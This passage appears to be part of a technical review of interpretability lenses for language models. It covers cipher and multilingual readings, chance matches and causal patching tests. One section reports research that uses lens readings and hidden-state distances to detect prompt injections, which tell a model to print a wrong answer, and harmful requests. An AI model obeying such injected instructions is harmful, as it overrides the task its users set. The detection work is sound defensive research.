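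For Llama-3.1-8B, the three methods succeeded on 36.0%, 42.5% and 30.2% of failures. If their successes were independent, all three would succeed together on about 4.6% of failures, but they did so on 13.4%. Agreement is therefore informative, though a shared error could also make the methods agree more often. The logit lens and the translator both use the model's unembedding, and in models with tied weights the probe uses the same matrix. When lenses disagree, as the language probes did, one may be wrong or they may be detecting different things.

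A second lens is only useful if it can correct the error in question. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) checks its logit lens results with a restricted tuned lens that can rescale each coordinate and add a constant, but can't mix coordinates. This lens would correct the toy model's constant "fish" error. But if an early layer stored "cat" on the "dog" axis, "dog" on the "fish" axis and "fish" on the "cat" axis, no lens of this kind could read all three correctly.

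Training a full translator on the unusual format may let it learn such a layout, but researchers must then test it on separate text. Ruscio and Thompson fitted their translator on 1,500 questions and tested it on 500 others, though they note that the two sets might share subjects. Overlap could be a bigger problem with ciphers. If "png" ("cat" in ROT13) occurs in both sets, the translator may have learned only which output usually follows that fragment. Leaving every "png" out of the training text would make the test harder.

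Even then, a good score only shows that the reading agrees with the model's output. A tuned lens translator can reach that agreement by predicting the next cipher fragment instead of the deciphered word.

### How often a word appears by chance

Researchers often look for a suspected word in a grid of readings, with one cell for each layer and position. If the word is the top token by chance in a fraction $p$ of cells, and the cells are independent, the probability of finding it at least once in $n$ cells is

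$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the chance $p$ of a match in any one cell is 0.1%, one position read at 32 layers (32 cells) has a 3% chance of at least one match. For a passage of 100 positions (3,200 cells), the chance rises to 96%. Finding "cat" somewhere in the readings of a whole paragraph therefore provides almost no evidence.

Accepting more words increases the chance of a match further. If any of twenty related words counts, and each appears in 0.1% of cells but never in the same cell as another, $p$ is 2%. A single position then gives a match 48% of the time.

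Real cells aren't independent. Each layer adds to the previous state, so a word that appears at layer 20 is likely to appear at layer 21 too. In the extreme case, all 32 layers at a position would always show the same word, leaving only 100 independent cells, and the chance of at least one match would fall to 9.5%. The true figure for a long passage is probably between 9.5% and 96%. The average number of matching cells is 3.2 in both cases, but dependent matches tend to occur in adjacent layers, so the same word at ten adjacent layers is much weaker evidence than ten independent matches.

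The lens's bias can have a larger effect than dependence. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens favours common words, and each of the ten most common tokens gets about 7.5% of the top readings on average. A word that kept this rate across 32 independent layers would appear at least once at a single position 92% of the time. Researchers should therefore estimate $p$ for each word and layer, using text in the same format where the word doesn't belong. A confidence threshold like the one in the ROT-13 study doesn't replace this estimate, because biased readings can be confident.

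Bias can also affect a whole class of words. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) looks for the numbers a model computes while it processes a row of filler dots. It reports that a Jacobian lens raises the scores of all number tokens together through the first two thirds of DeepSeek V3, so a count of how often the right number appears among the top tokens would be too high. Ranking the right number only against other integers removes this problem, much as Ruscio and Thompson's decoys do.

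Choosing the best layer after seeing the results creates a similar error. Suppose a lens gives the right word 10% of the time by chance, and a researcher tests it on 20 words at 32 independent layers. There is a 76% chance that at least one layer scores 25% or more. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the layer on one set of texts and report its accuracy on another. More examples also help, since a layer is unlikely to score that far above 10% by chance over hundreds of words.

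### Can the course of the readings flag unusual input?

The readings may be useful as a warning even if the words in them are unreliable. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested this with prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker adds to a prompt to make a model ignore its original task. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine tasks, with and without a sentence telling it to print a particular wrong answer.

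For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities the lens gave to the possible answers at every layer. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to the records from normal prompts only, so the detectors had no examples of the attack to learn from. As a baseline, they measured how far the middle layer's hidden state lay from the states of normal prompts, allowing for how much those states usually vary.

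The scores below are AUROC values, meaning the probability that a detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover the scores of the two detectors.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden-state distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.99–1.00 | 0.61–0.89 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 0.98–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 |
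| QNLI | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.93 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79–0.90 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61–0.78 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.71–0.81 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.59–0.73 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.68–0.74 | 0.55–0.68 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.62–0.64 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens separated the prompts almost perfectly on five tasks and much less well on the other four. The distance measure, which needs no lens, did at least as well on every task except ARC-Challenge. The test favoured the lenses because the attack told the model which answer to give and the detectors tracked the probabilities of the answers. A cipher that changes the wording without changing the answer might be much harder to detect this way.

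More recent detectors often use the entropy of the readings, which is high when a lens spreads probability over many tokens. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, applied the logit lens at about 69% of each model's depth and tracked entropy from token to token through the prompt. Their best measure for Llama and Qwen was the share of steps on which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful requests. That direction was downward in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but upward in Gemma-7B. The average AUROC was 0.94 for Llama and Qwen and 0.76 for Gemma.

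When the comparison used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the averages fell to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44. Scores below 0.5 mean the method tended to rate the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that it detects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. They haven't yet compared it with simpler signals such as prompt length. In Qwen, the same measure at the final layer scored 0.93, so the intermediate readings added very little.

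Other methods use the readings to warn of different problems. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) records the entropy of three logit lens readings at each layer to detect false answers. *LogitTrace* (2025) tracks the probabilities of digits across layers to find test questions that a model may have seen in training. None of these methods depends on the displayed words being correct. If a lens distorts similar states in similar ways, a detector can learn the pattern even when every top token is wrong.

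### Detecting typos with a sparse autoencoder

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measured how unusual an input is without using the vocabulary. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild a model's hidden states from a set of features. An unfamiliar state should be harder to rebuild or need more features, including rare ones. They combined both signs in an "energy score":

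$$F(h) = \frac{\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The rebuilt state is $\hat{h}$, and $s$ is the median error on the training text. The strength of feature $i$ is $z_i$, and $p_i$ is how often it is active in training. A feature active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength to the score, while one active half the time adds nothing.

The main test used a small GPT-2 model trained only on simple generated stories, which presumably contained no typos. The model read single characters, so a typo couldn't change how the tokenizer split a word. Most typo experiments don't separate misspelling from unusual tokenization in this way. The researchers swapped neighbouring letters, replaced letters with ones from nearby keys, or changed capitalisation. With a typo in every word, the model's layer 6 states activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text.

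They then compared the energy score with two older measures, again using AUROC:

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Mahalanobis distance, like the baseline in the prompt-injection experiment, measures how far a state lies from the usual ones. It did nearly as well as the energy score, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the sparse autoencoder. Entropy did much worse, especially when there were few typos.

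Typos in 80% of the words raised Llama 3.1 8B's average energy score from 771.8 to 858.9, but the scores of clean and misspelled text overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues suggest that Llama had already seen many typos in training. The same may be true of ROT-13 and Base64, which are common enough online that a large model's states on them might not look very unusual.

Some of the extra features that Suresh and colleagues describe as spurious could correctly represent that a word is misspelled, although Llama's accuracy on MMLU questions did fall as typos increased. The score also measures unfamiliarity of any kind. In the small model, Shakespeare's text averaged 600.4 with no added typos, while stories with typos in half their words averaged 568.7.

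### Unusual inputs with true readings

An unusual input can still produce a true reading. For example, the input-embedding lens showed the correct spelling of a misspelled word. A check that flagged every input with a typo would cast doubt on all such readings. Similarly, a lens that shows the attacker's wrong answer after a prompt injection may correctly show what the model is about to write.

A false reading can also come from a state that looks normal. If the toy model stores a deciphered "cat" on an axis that ordinary text never uses, a distance measure flags the state. But if ordinary text uses that axis for "fish", the state looks normal and the lens still misreads it.

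## Do the readings hold up when activations are changed?

Some readings hold up when activations are changed. On ordinary text, the directions that most affect the tuned lens also affect the model, and in translation, the logit lens and activation patching largely agree on the layer where a new script appears. But several interventions show that a lens can display the right word and still mislead readers about how the model uses it. Nobody seems to have tested lens readings of ciphers or reversed text this way.

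### What each intervention can show

Suppose a lens shows "cat" at layer 20 while the model works out what sound an animal makes. Researchers can test the reading in several ways, and success supports a different claim in each case:

| Intervention | Change at layer 20 | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Remove the direction that the lens labels "cat" | The model needed something along that direction |
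| Patching a whole state | Put in the state from a prompt about a dog | The new state contains enough to change the answer |
| Patching one direction | Replace only the "cat" component with the value from the dog prompt | That component is enough to change the answer |
| Steering | Add more of the "cat" direction than the prompt produced | The model responds to the direction, though perhaps not at its usual strength |

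An edit succeeds if it produces the specific change that the researcher predicted, such as "meow" turning into "woof". If the model starts writing gibberish, the edit has only done damage. Steering gives the weakest support for a reading, because a strong enough push can probably make a model write "cat" in almost any text. Patching a whole state uses only states that real prompts produced, but, as in the Eiffel Tower example, it doesn't test the lens's label. Patching one direction tests the label, but it creates a state that no prompt produced.

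### The tuned lens's own tests

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same parts of the hidden state as the model does. Their method, causal basis extraction, starts by measuring how much each direction matters to the lens. To erase a direction $v$ of length 1 from a state $h$, they set the state's component along it to the average over many texts:

$$h' = h + \langle \bar{h} - h,\, v\rangle\, v$$

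A direction's influence is the average KL divergence between the lens's readings before and after that direction is erased. A search over 131,072 tokens from the Pile finds the most influential direction, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.

Next, they erased each of these directions from the model's states at every position and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model, so the lens wasn't relying on information that the model doesn't use. The model was slightly more sensitive than the lens, and erasing even the least important direction changed its output by at least 0.002 bits. This is expected, since later positions can use parts of a state that have nothing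 to do with the next token.

The 0.89 is based only on the sizes of the effects, so a lens could score well while giving the wrong words. For example, the logit lens reads the toy model's early "cat" state, (0, 2, 0), as "dog". Setting axis 2 to zero lowers the lens's probability for "dog" from 0.79 to 0.33 and the model's probability for "cat" from 0.91 to 0.33. Both effects are large, even though the lens gives the wrong word.

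A second test, stimulus-response alignment, would catch this error. The stimulus $S$ is the change in the lens's log-probabilities after an edit, and the response $R$ is the change in the model's final log-probabilities. The score is their cosine similarity:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\langle S, R\rangle_w}{\lVert S\rVert_w\,\lVert R\rVert_w}$$

The weights $w$ are the model's original probabilities, so rare tokens have little effect on the score, and each change is measured relative to its weighted average. A score of 1 means the edit moved both distributions the same way. In the toy example the score is −0.69, because the edit lowers the probability of "dog" in the lens's distribution but of "cat" in the model's.

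Belrose and colleagues edited the model's hidden state one token at a time, replacing its components along the lens's ten most influential directions with those from a randomly chosen text. They then measured alignment, meaning how closely the change in the lens's reading matched the change in the model's output. In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The rise with depth is partly inevitable, because fewer layers separate the lens from the output it is supposed to match.

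Another test used the lenses to choose what to edit. Each feed-forward network adds combinations of fixed vectors to the hidden state, and a lens can convert such a vector into a list of tokens. In OPT-125M, switching off the 20 vectors whose tokens looked most toxic reduced the share of toxic outputs from 50% to 43% when the logit lens supplied the token lists and to 39% when the tuned lens did, with almost no loss in general prediction. This result supports the token lists more directly than either of the other tests does, but the same edit made no significant difference in four other small models.

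### Why these results don't cover ciphers

All the influences are averages over ordinary text. Suppose the model uses a direction only for ROT-13, erasing it changes the output by 1 bit per ROT-13 token, and one token in 10,000 belongs to a ROT-13 message. The direction's average influence is then 0.0001 bits, a twentieth of the smallest value at layer 18, and the search sample would contain only about 13 ROT-13 tokens. The lens could misread this direction completely without noticeably lowering the correlation of 0.89.

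The extreme case is the toy model whose ordinary text never uses axis 3. Erasing that axis on ordinary text changes neither the lens's reading nor the model's output, so the lens appears to match the model. Yet the lens misreads a deciphered "cat" on that axis as "fish".

Neither method depends on what the text means, so researchers could repeat both on ROT-13 with the existing translators. Stimulus-response alignment would be more useful. If changes that lower the model's probability of "cat" lower the lens's probability of "fish" instead, the alignment on cipher text should be poor even if the influences match. The models in the original tests were also very small, so testing a current open model would be more relevant.

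### Moving a word without its language

Multilingual models have had more causal testing than models reading ciphers. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts at a time. In their illustration, one prompt asks for the Italian for a German word meaning "book", and the other asks for the Chinese for a French word meaning "lemon". They copied the hidden state at the last token of the Italian prompt into the same layer of the Chinese prompt. The answer depended on the layer:

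| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

This pattern is averaged over 200 pairs of prompts. From about layer 12, the last position carries the instruction to write Italian, and a few layers later it also carries the word. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on recalling facts found the opposite order.

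This result suggests that an English reading in Llama-2 doesn't mean the state will lead to English output. In the largest model, English words led from about halfway through the network until the last ten of its 80 layers. If the 7B version keeps the same proportions, its English readings run from roughly layer 16 to layer 28. Copying a state from most of those layers made the model write "libro". So the lens probably reads these states as the English "book" even though they already specify Italian output.

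Dumas and colleagues tested whether the model represents a word's meaning separately from its language. They reasoned that if every representation were specific to a language, averaging the states for "book" across several languages would give a useless mixture. They averaged the states at the last token of the word to be translated and inserted the result into the "lemon" prompt at every layer from a chosen one to the last. The model then translated "book" into Chinese, and did so better than when given a state from a single language. Six other models, including Llama 2 70B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, gave similar results.

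This is good evidence that the languages share a representation, but not that the shared part is neutral. In the toy model of meanings and languages, suppose that German, French and Italian input all produce the state (3, 0, 1, 0), where the third number is a lean towards English. Their average is the same state, with the same lean towards English. It would work perfectly in the patch, and the logit lens would still decode it as "cat".

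The improvement in translation is also hard to interpret. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) patched shared concepts into translation prompts at different stages of EuroLLM's training. They found that the shared concepts emerge early in training, but that some apparent gains came from a change in the model's behaviour rather than better translation. For example, the patch could make the model pick a different sense of an ambiguous word. The English word "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and averaging its representation with that of the Spanish word for the animal would favour the animal sense.

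The averaging experiment also limits which layers' readings are relevant to the model's answer. When the replacement started at layer 16 or later, the model still answered "lemon", presumably because later positions had already received the relevant information from the word. A lens might correctly show "book" at that position in layer 25, even though the translation no longer depends on it. The same explanation fits the character-level experiments, where removing recovered words from late layers had only a weak effect.

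### Romanised readings of other scripts

When a model writes Hindi in its usual Devanagari script, the logit lens sometimes shows pieces of the word in Latin letters first. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) give the example of Llama-2 7B translating the French word for "door" into Hindi, which is "darwaza" in Latin letters. Fragments such as "aza" appear between layers 20 and 29, before the Devanagari. Saji and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for the same reason as Wendler and colleagues.

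In the last ten layers of Gemma-2 9B, romanised fragments with a probability above 0.1 appeared in six of the seven languages tested, all but Chinese. They appeared in no more than 1% of steps at the first token of a word, but in most languages this rose to as much as about 20% at the last token. Partway through a word, however, any substring of the romanised form counted as a match, including single letters. Counting fragments of unrelated romanised words in the same readings would show how many of these matches are accidental.

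Saji and colleagues then used patching to compare words written in their native script with the same words in Latin letters. They took the states from prompts that translate a Hindi word into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Malayalam into Italian. The probability of the transferred word was almost the same whether the Hindi was in Devanagari or Latin letters, with a KL divergence below 0.01. The model therefore encodes much the same concept from either script.

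This doesn't test the romanised readings, which appear while the model is writing a non-Latin script. The patches changed how the model read the word, and every answer was in Italian, which uses Latin letters. The model could share concepts between scripts without spelling out "darwaza" before it writes the Devanagari.

*The Latin Substrate* comes closer because it intervenes on the choice of output script. The researchers averaged a model's hidden states on 900 sentences in their native script and on the same sentences in Latin letters, then added the difference between the two averages at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding this difference at moderate strength usually switched the script while largely preserving the meaning. A difference vector built only from Hindi and Arabic also turned Russian, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters in most cases. The reversed vector did not consistently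 produce one script, and sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic and French towards Arabic script.

They also looked for the attention heads that carry this choice, by copying the output of one head at a time between prompts in the two scripts. Five heads in the later layers stood out. The table shows how often copying their outputs switched the script of Hindi text over 70 new prompts:

| Change of script | Patching only the first generated token | Patching every token |
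|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36% | 100% |
| Devanagari to Latin | 4% | 77% |

Intervening on five random heads never switched Latin output to Devanagari. These results are strong evidence that the model can choose a script separately from much of the content. They are also consistent with the romanised readings, since a model that falls back on Latin letters might well show them in the lens before its native-script heads act. But the interventions replace the choice of script rather than the fragment that the lens displays.

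A more direct test would take a model that is about to write the Devanagari for "ka" and replace only the component that the lens labels "ka" with a component for "ma". If the romanised fragment is a real intermediate step, the model should write the Devanagari for "ma". If it still writes the Devanagari for "ka", the romanised fragment may be a by-product.

### English early, other scripts later

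*Language Defaults Before Content* offers the best direct comparison between lens readings and interventions, with both run on the same translation prompts. Its main model was Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. The researchers chose sentences that the model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. One layer at a time, they copied the last token's state from the well-translated prompt into the badly translated one and recorded where the output language changed.

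| Output | Where patching usually changes the language | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|---|
| English and other widely used languages in Latin script | Layers 15–17 | Latin script at about 0.50 until layer 15, then 0.56 at layer 16 and 0.81 at layer 17 |
| Russian | Layers 22–24 | Cyrillic at 0.05–0.10 until layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 |
| Chinese | Layers 22–24 | Chinese characters rise at layer 24 |

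Patching does not use the unembedding at the intermediate layer, so the two methods could easily have disagreed. Their agreement is good evidence that the lens places the change of script at about the right layer. The lens is less accurate for English words. When the model translated into Norwegian, English function words such as "the" had a probability of only 0.012 at layer 16 and peaked at 0.47 at layer 22. Patching can therefore switch the output to English several layers before English words become prominent in a lens reading.

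A patch from the good prompt could work by supplying the content of the sentence or just by making the model write English. At layer 16, the state from an unrelated sentence and the average over all the good prompts both worked as well as the state from the matching sentence, which suggests that the English signal there reflects the output language more than the content. On a score for overlap with a correct English translation, the matching and unrelated states each raised the result by 28.5 points, and adding the average difference between the good and bad prompts raised it by 29.4.

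The content of the individual sentence only starts to matter at layer 17. In a separate reading test with four options per question, patching in the state for the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Patching in the state for a different question never did better than chance. So at layer 16, the last position pushes the model towards English in the same way for every sentence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has already composed the answer in English there.

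Two other models showed the same order at different depths:

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Choice between close languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Layer 16 of 34 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Layer 18 of 32 | Layer 19 | Layer 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 13 of 32 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

The stages overlap more in Llama, where the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13. The pattern also fits the earlier Llama 2 result. Italian is a widely used language in Latin script, so we would expect a patch to transfer the language early. With a prompt asking for Chinese, the language might not have come before the word.

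Lens readings and patching can agree on the layer where a distinction appears but not on its strength. The lens begins to separate Norwegian from Swedish at layer 24, and 50 sparse autoencoder features can reproduce 91–95% of the average difference between the two prompts' states around that depth. Yet patching at the last position switched at most 12% of outputs from Norwegian to Swedish. The distinction is clearly decodable around layer 24, but it has little causal effect at the last position.

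This may be partly because the patch acted only on the first generated token. Closely related languages often begin a sentence with the same word, and once the model had written a shared first word, nothing in the text would indicate that it should continue in Swedish. In the script experiment, repeating the patch at every token raised the success rate from 36% to 100%, so that would be worth trying here too.

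*Language Defaults Before Content* gives a plausible account of English as a default, but the model may already represent "Russian" at another position, such as the language's name in the prompt, and copy it to the last position only at layer 24. The researchers warn against treating a failed patch as proof that a signal is absent.

### How interventions go wrong

An ablation can rest on the same wrong assumption as the lens. Researchers often remove "cat" by removing its unembedding direction, which assumes that the model stores "cat" along that direction at the layer being tested. In the toy model, removing the unembedding's "cat" direction from (0, 2, 0) changes nothing, so "cat" appears to be unused, while removing the "dog" direction destroys the answer "cat". Researchers can avoid this assumption by finding the direction from a comparison of the model's states on texts about cats and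 texts about dogs.

The choice of replacement value can also mislead. Belrose and colleagues used averages because setting a component to zero may push a state outside its normal range. Later layers may depend on a component that is large in every text, even if it carries no information. But an average from ordinary text can also push a cipher state outside its normal range. Suppose axis 3 averages 3 on plain text, where later layers remove it, and is zero on ROT-13, where they don't remove it. Replacing it with the plain-text average changes the cipher state from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 3). The probability of "cat" falls from 0.79 to 0.26, although axis 3 held nothing about the message. A value from another ROT-13 prompt would be a fairer replacement.

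Patching a single direction can create a route to the answer that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 2 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 without patching, but a positive value would make the model answer "cat". A lens has mixed the two into one "cat" direction, (1, 1). Replacing the component along this direction in the dog state, (−2, 0), with the value from the cat state gives (0, 2), and the model answers "cat". The patch looks like a success, but the second number was 0 in both original prompts, so the model must normally get its answer from elsewhere. Replacing the whole dog state with the cat state, (2, 0), reveals this because it has no effect.

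A null result is ambiguous because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warned. *The Latin Substrate* reports that setting the ten strongest script heads to zero changed only 20% of native-script outputs to Latin letters. Other parts of the model evidently produced the native script in the remaining 80%.

### A test for a cipher prompt

The ROT-13 readings have not been tested causally, but existing tools could do it. The main difficulty is that copying the activations for an encoded word into another prompt may transfer only its letters, which the model then deciphers again. A successful result therefore wouldn't show that the copied activations contained the English word. Using two different codes separates these possibilities, because some strings decode to a different word in each code.

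The source prompt explains ROT-13, which turns "cold" into "pbyq", and asks for the French translation of "pbyq", which should be "froid". The receiving prompt explains a code that moves every letter 10 places instead of 13. In this code, "pbyq" means "frog" and "wsvu" means "milk". The prompt asks for the French translation of "wsvu", which should be "lait". The experimenter copies the states of all the tokens of "pbyq" over those of "wsvu" at one layer, then repeats this at every layer. The two strings must have the same number of tokens.

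| Answer after the patch | Most likely explanation | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| "Grenouille" (frog) | The states carried the letters, and the model deciphered them with the 10-place code | Early layers |
| "Froid" (cold) | The states carried the deciphered word | Middle layers |
| "Lait" (milk) | Later positions had already read the original word | Late layers |

The useful reading is taken at the last piece of "pbyq" and decoded through the input embedding, since the standard lenses would mostly show the next token there. If "cold" appears in the same layers where the patch gives "froid", the reading has causal support. If "cold" appears while the patch still gives "grenouille", the word may be decodable without the model using it. If "cold" appears only in layers where the patch gives "lait", the model may have represented the word correctly but too late to affect this answer.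 If the lens shows nothing while the patch gives "froid", the lens has failed to detect the word.

Several controls would make the result more convincing:

- Copy the states of "wsvu" from a differently worded prompt in the 10-place code. The answer should stay "lait", or the copying itself is doing damage.
- Copy "obbx", which is "book" in ROT-13. The answer should change to "livre", not "froid".
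- Copy states from other positions in the source prompt into the matching positions of the receiving prompt. These should not produce "froid".
- Put the explanation of ROT-13 after "pbyq" in the source prompt. The states at the word can't then contain the rule, so "froid" would suggest that the model tries ROT-13 by default.

The states might still carry the letters together with the instruction to move them 13 places, leaving later positions to decipher the word. To check this, researchers can find the direction that separates "cold" from "milk" in plain English and copy only that component. A rise in "froid" would show that the encoded word shares a usable representation with the plain one. Repeating the patch with the lens's own direction for "cold" tests whether the lens's label is right. If the plain-English direction works and the lens's direction doesn't, the model has deciphered the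 word but the lens is reading the wrong direction.

The model must answer both prompts correctly before any patching, which may rule out many open models, since the 10-place code is much rarer than ROT-13. An easier version uses a three-place code for the source prompt, where "cold" is written "frog", and plain English for the receiving prompt. Either version would need more than one pair of words, and English has other pairs that differ by a fixed shift, such as "sleep" and "bunny" or "arena" and "river". Researchers could use some pairs to choose the layers and report results on the rest.
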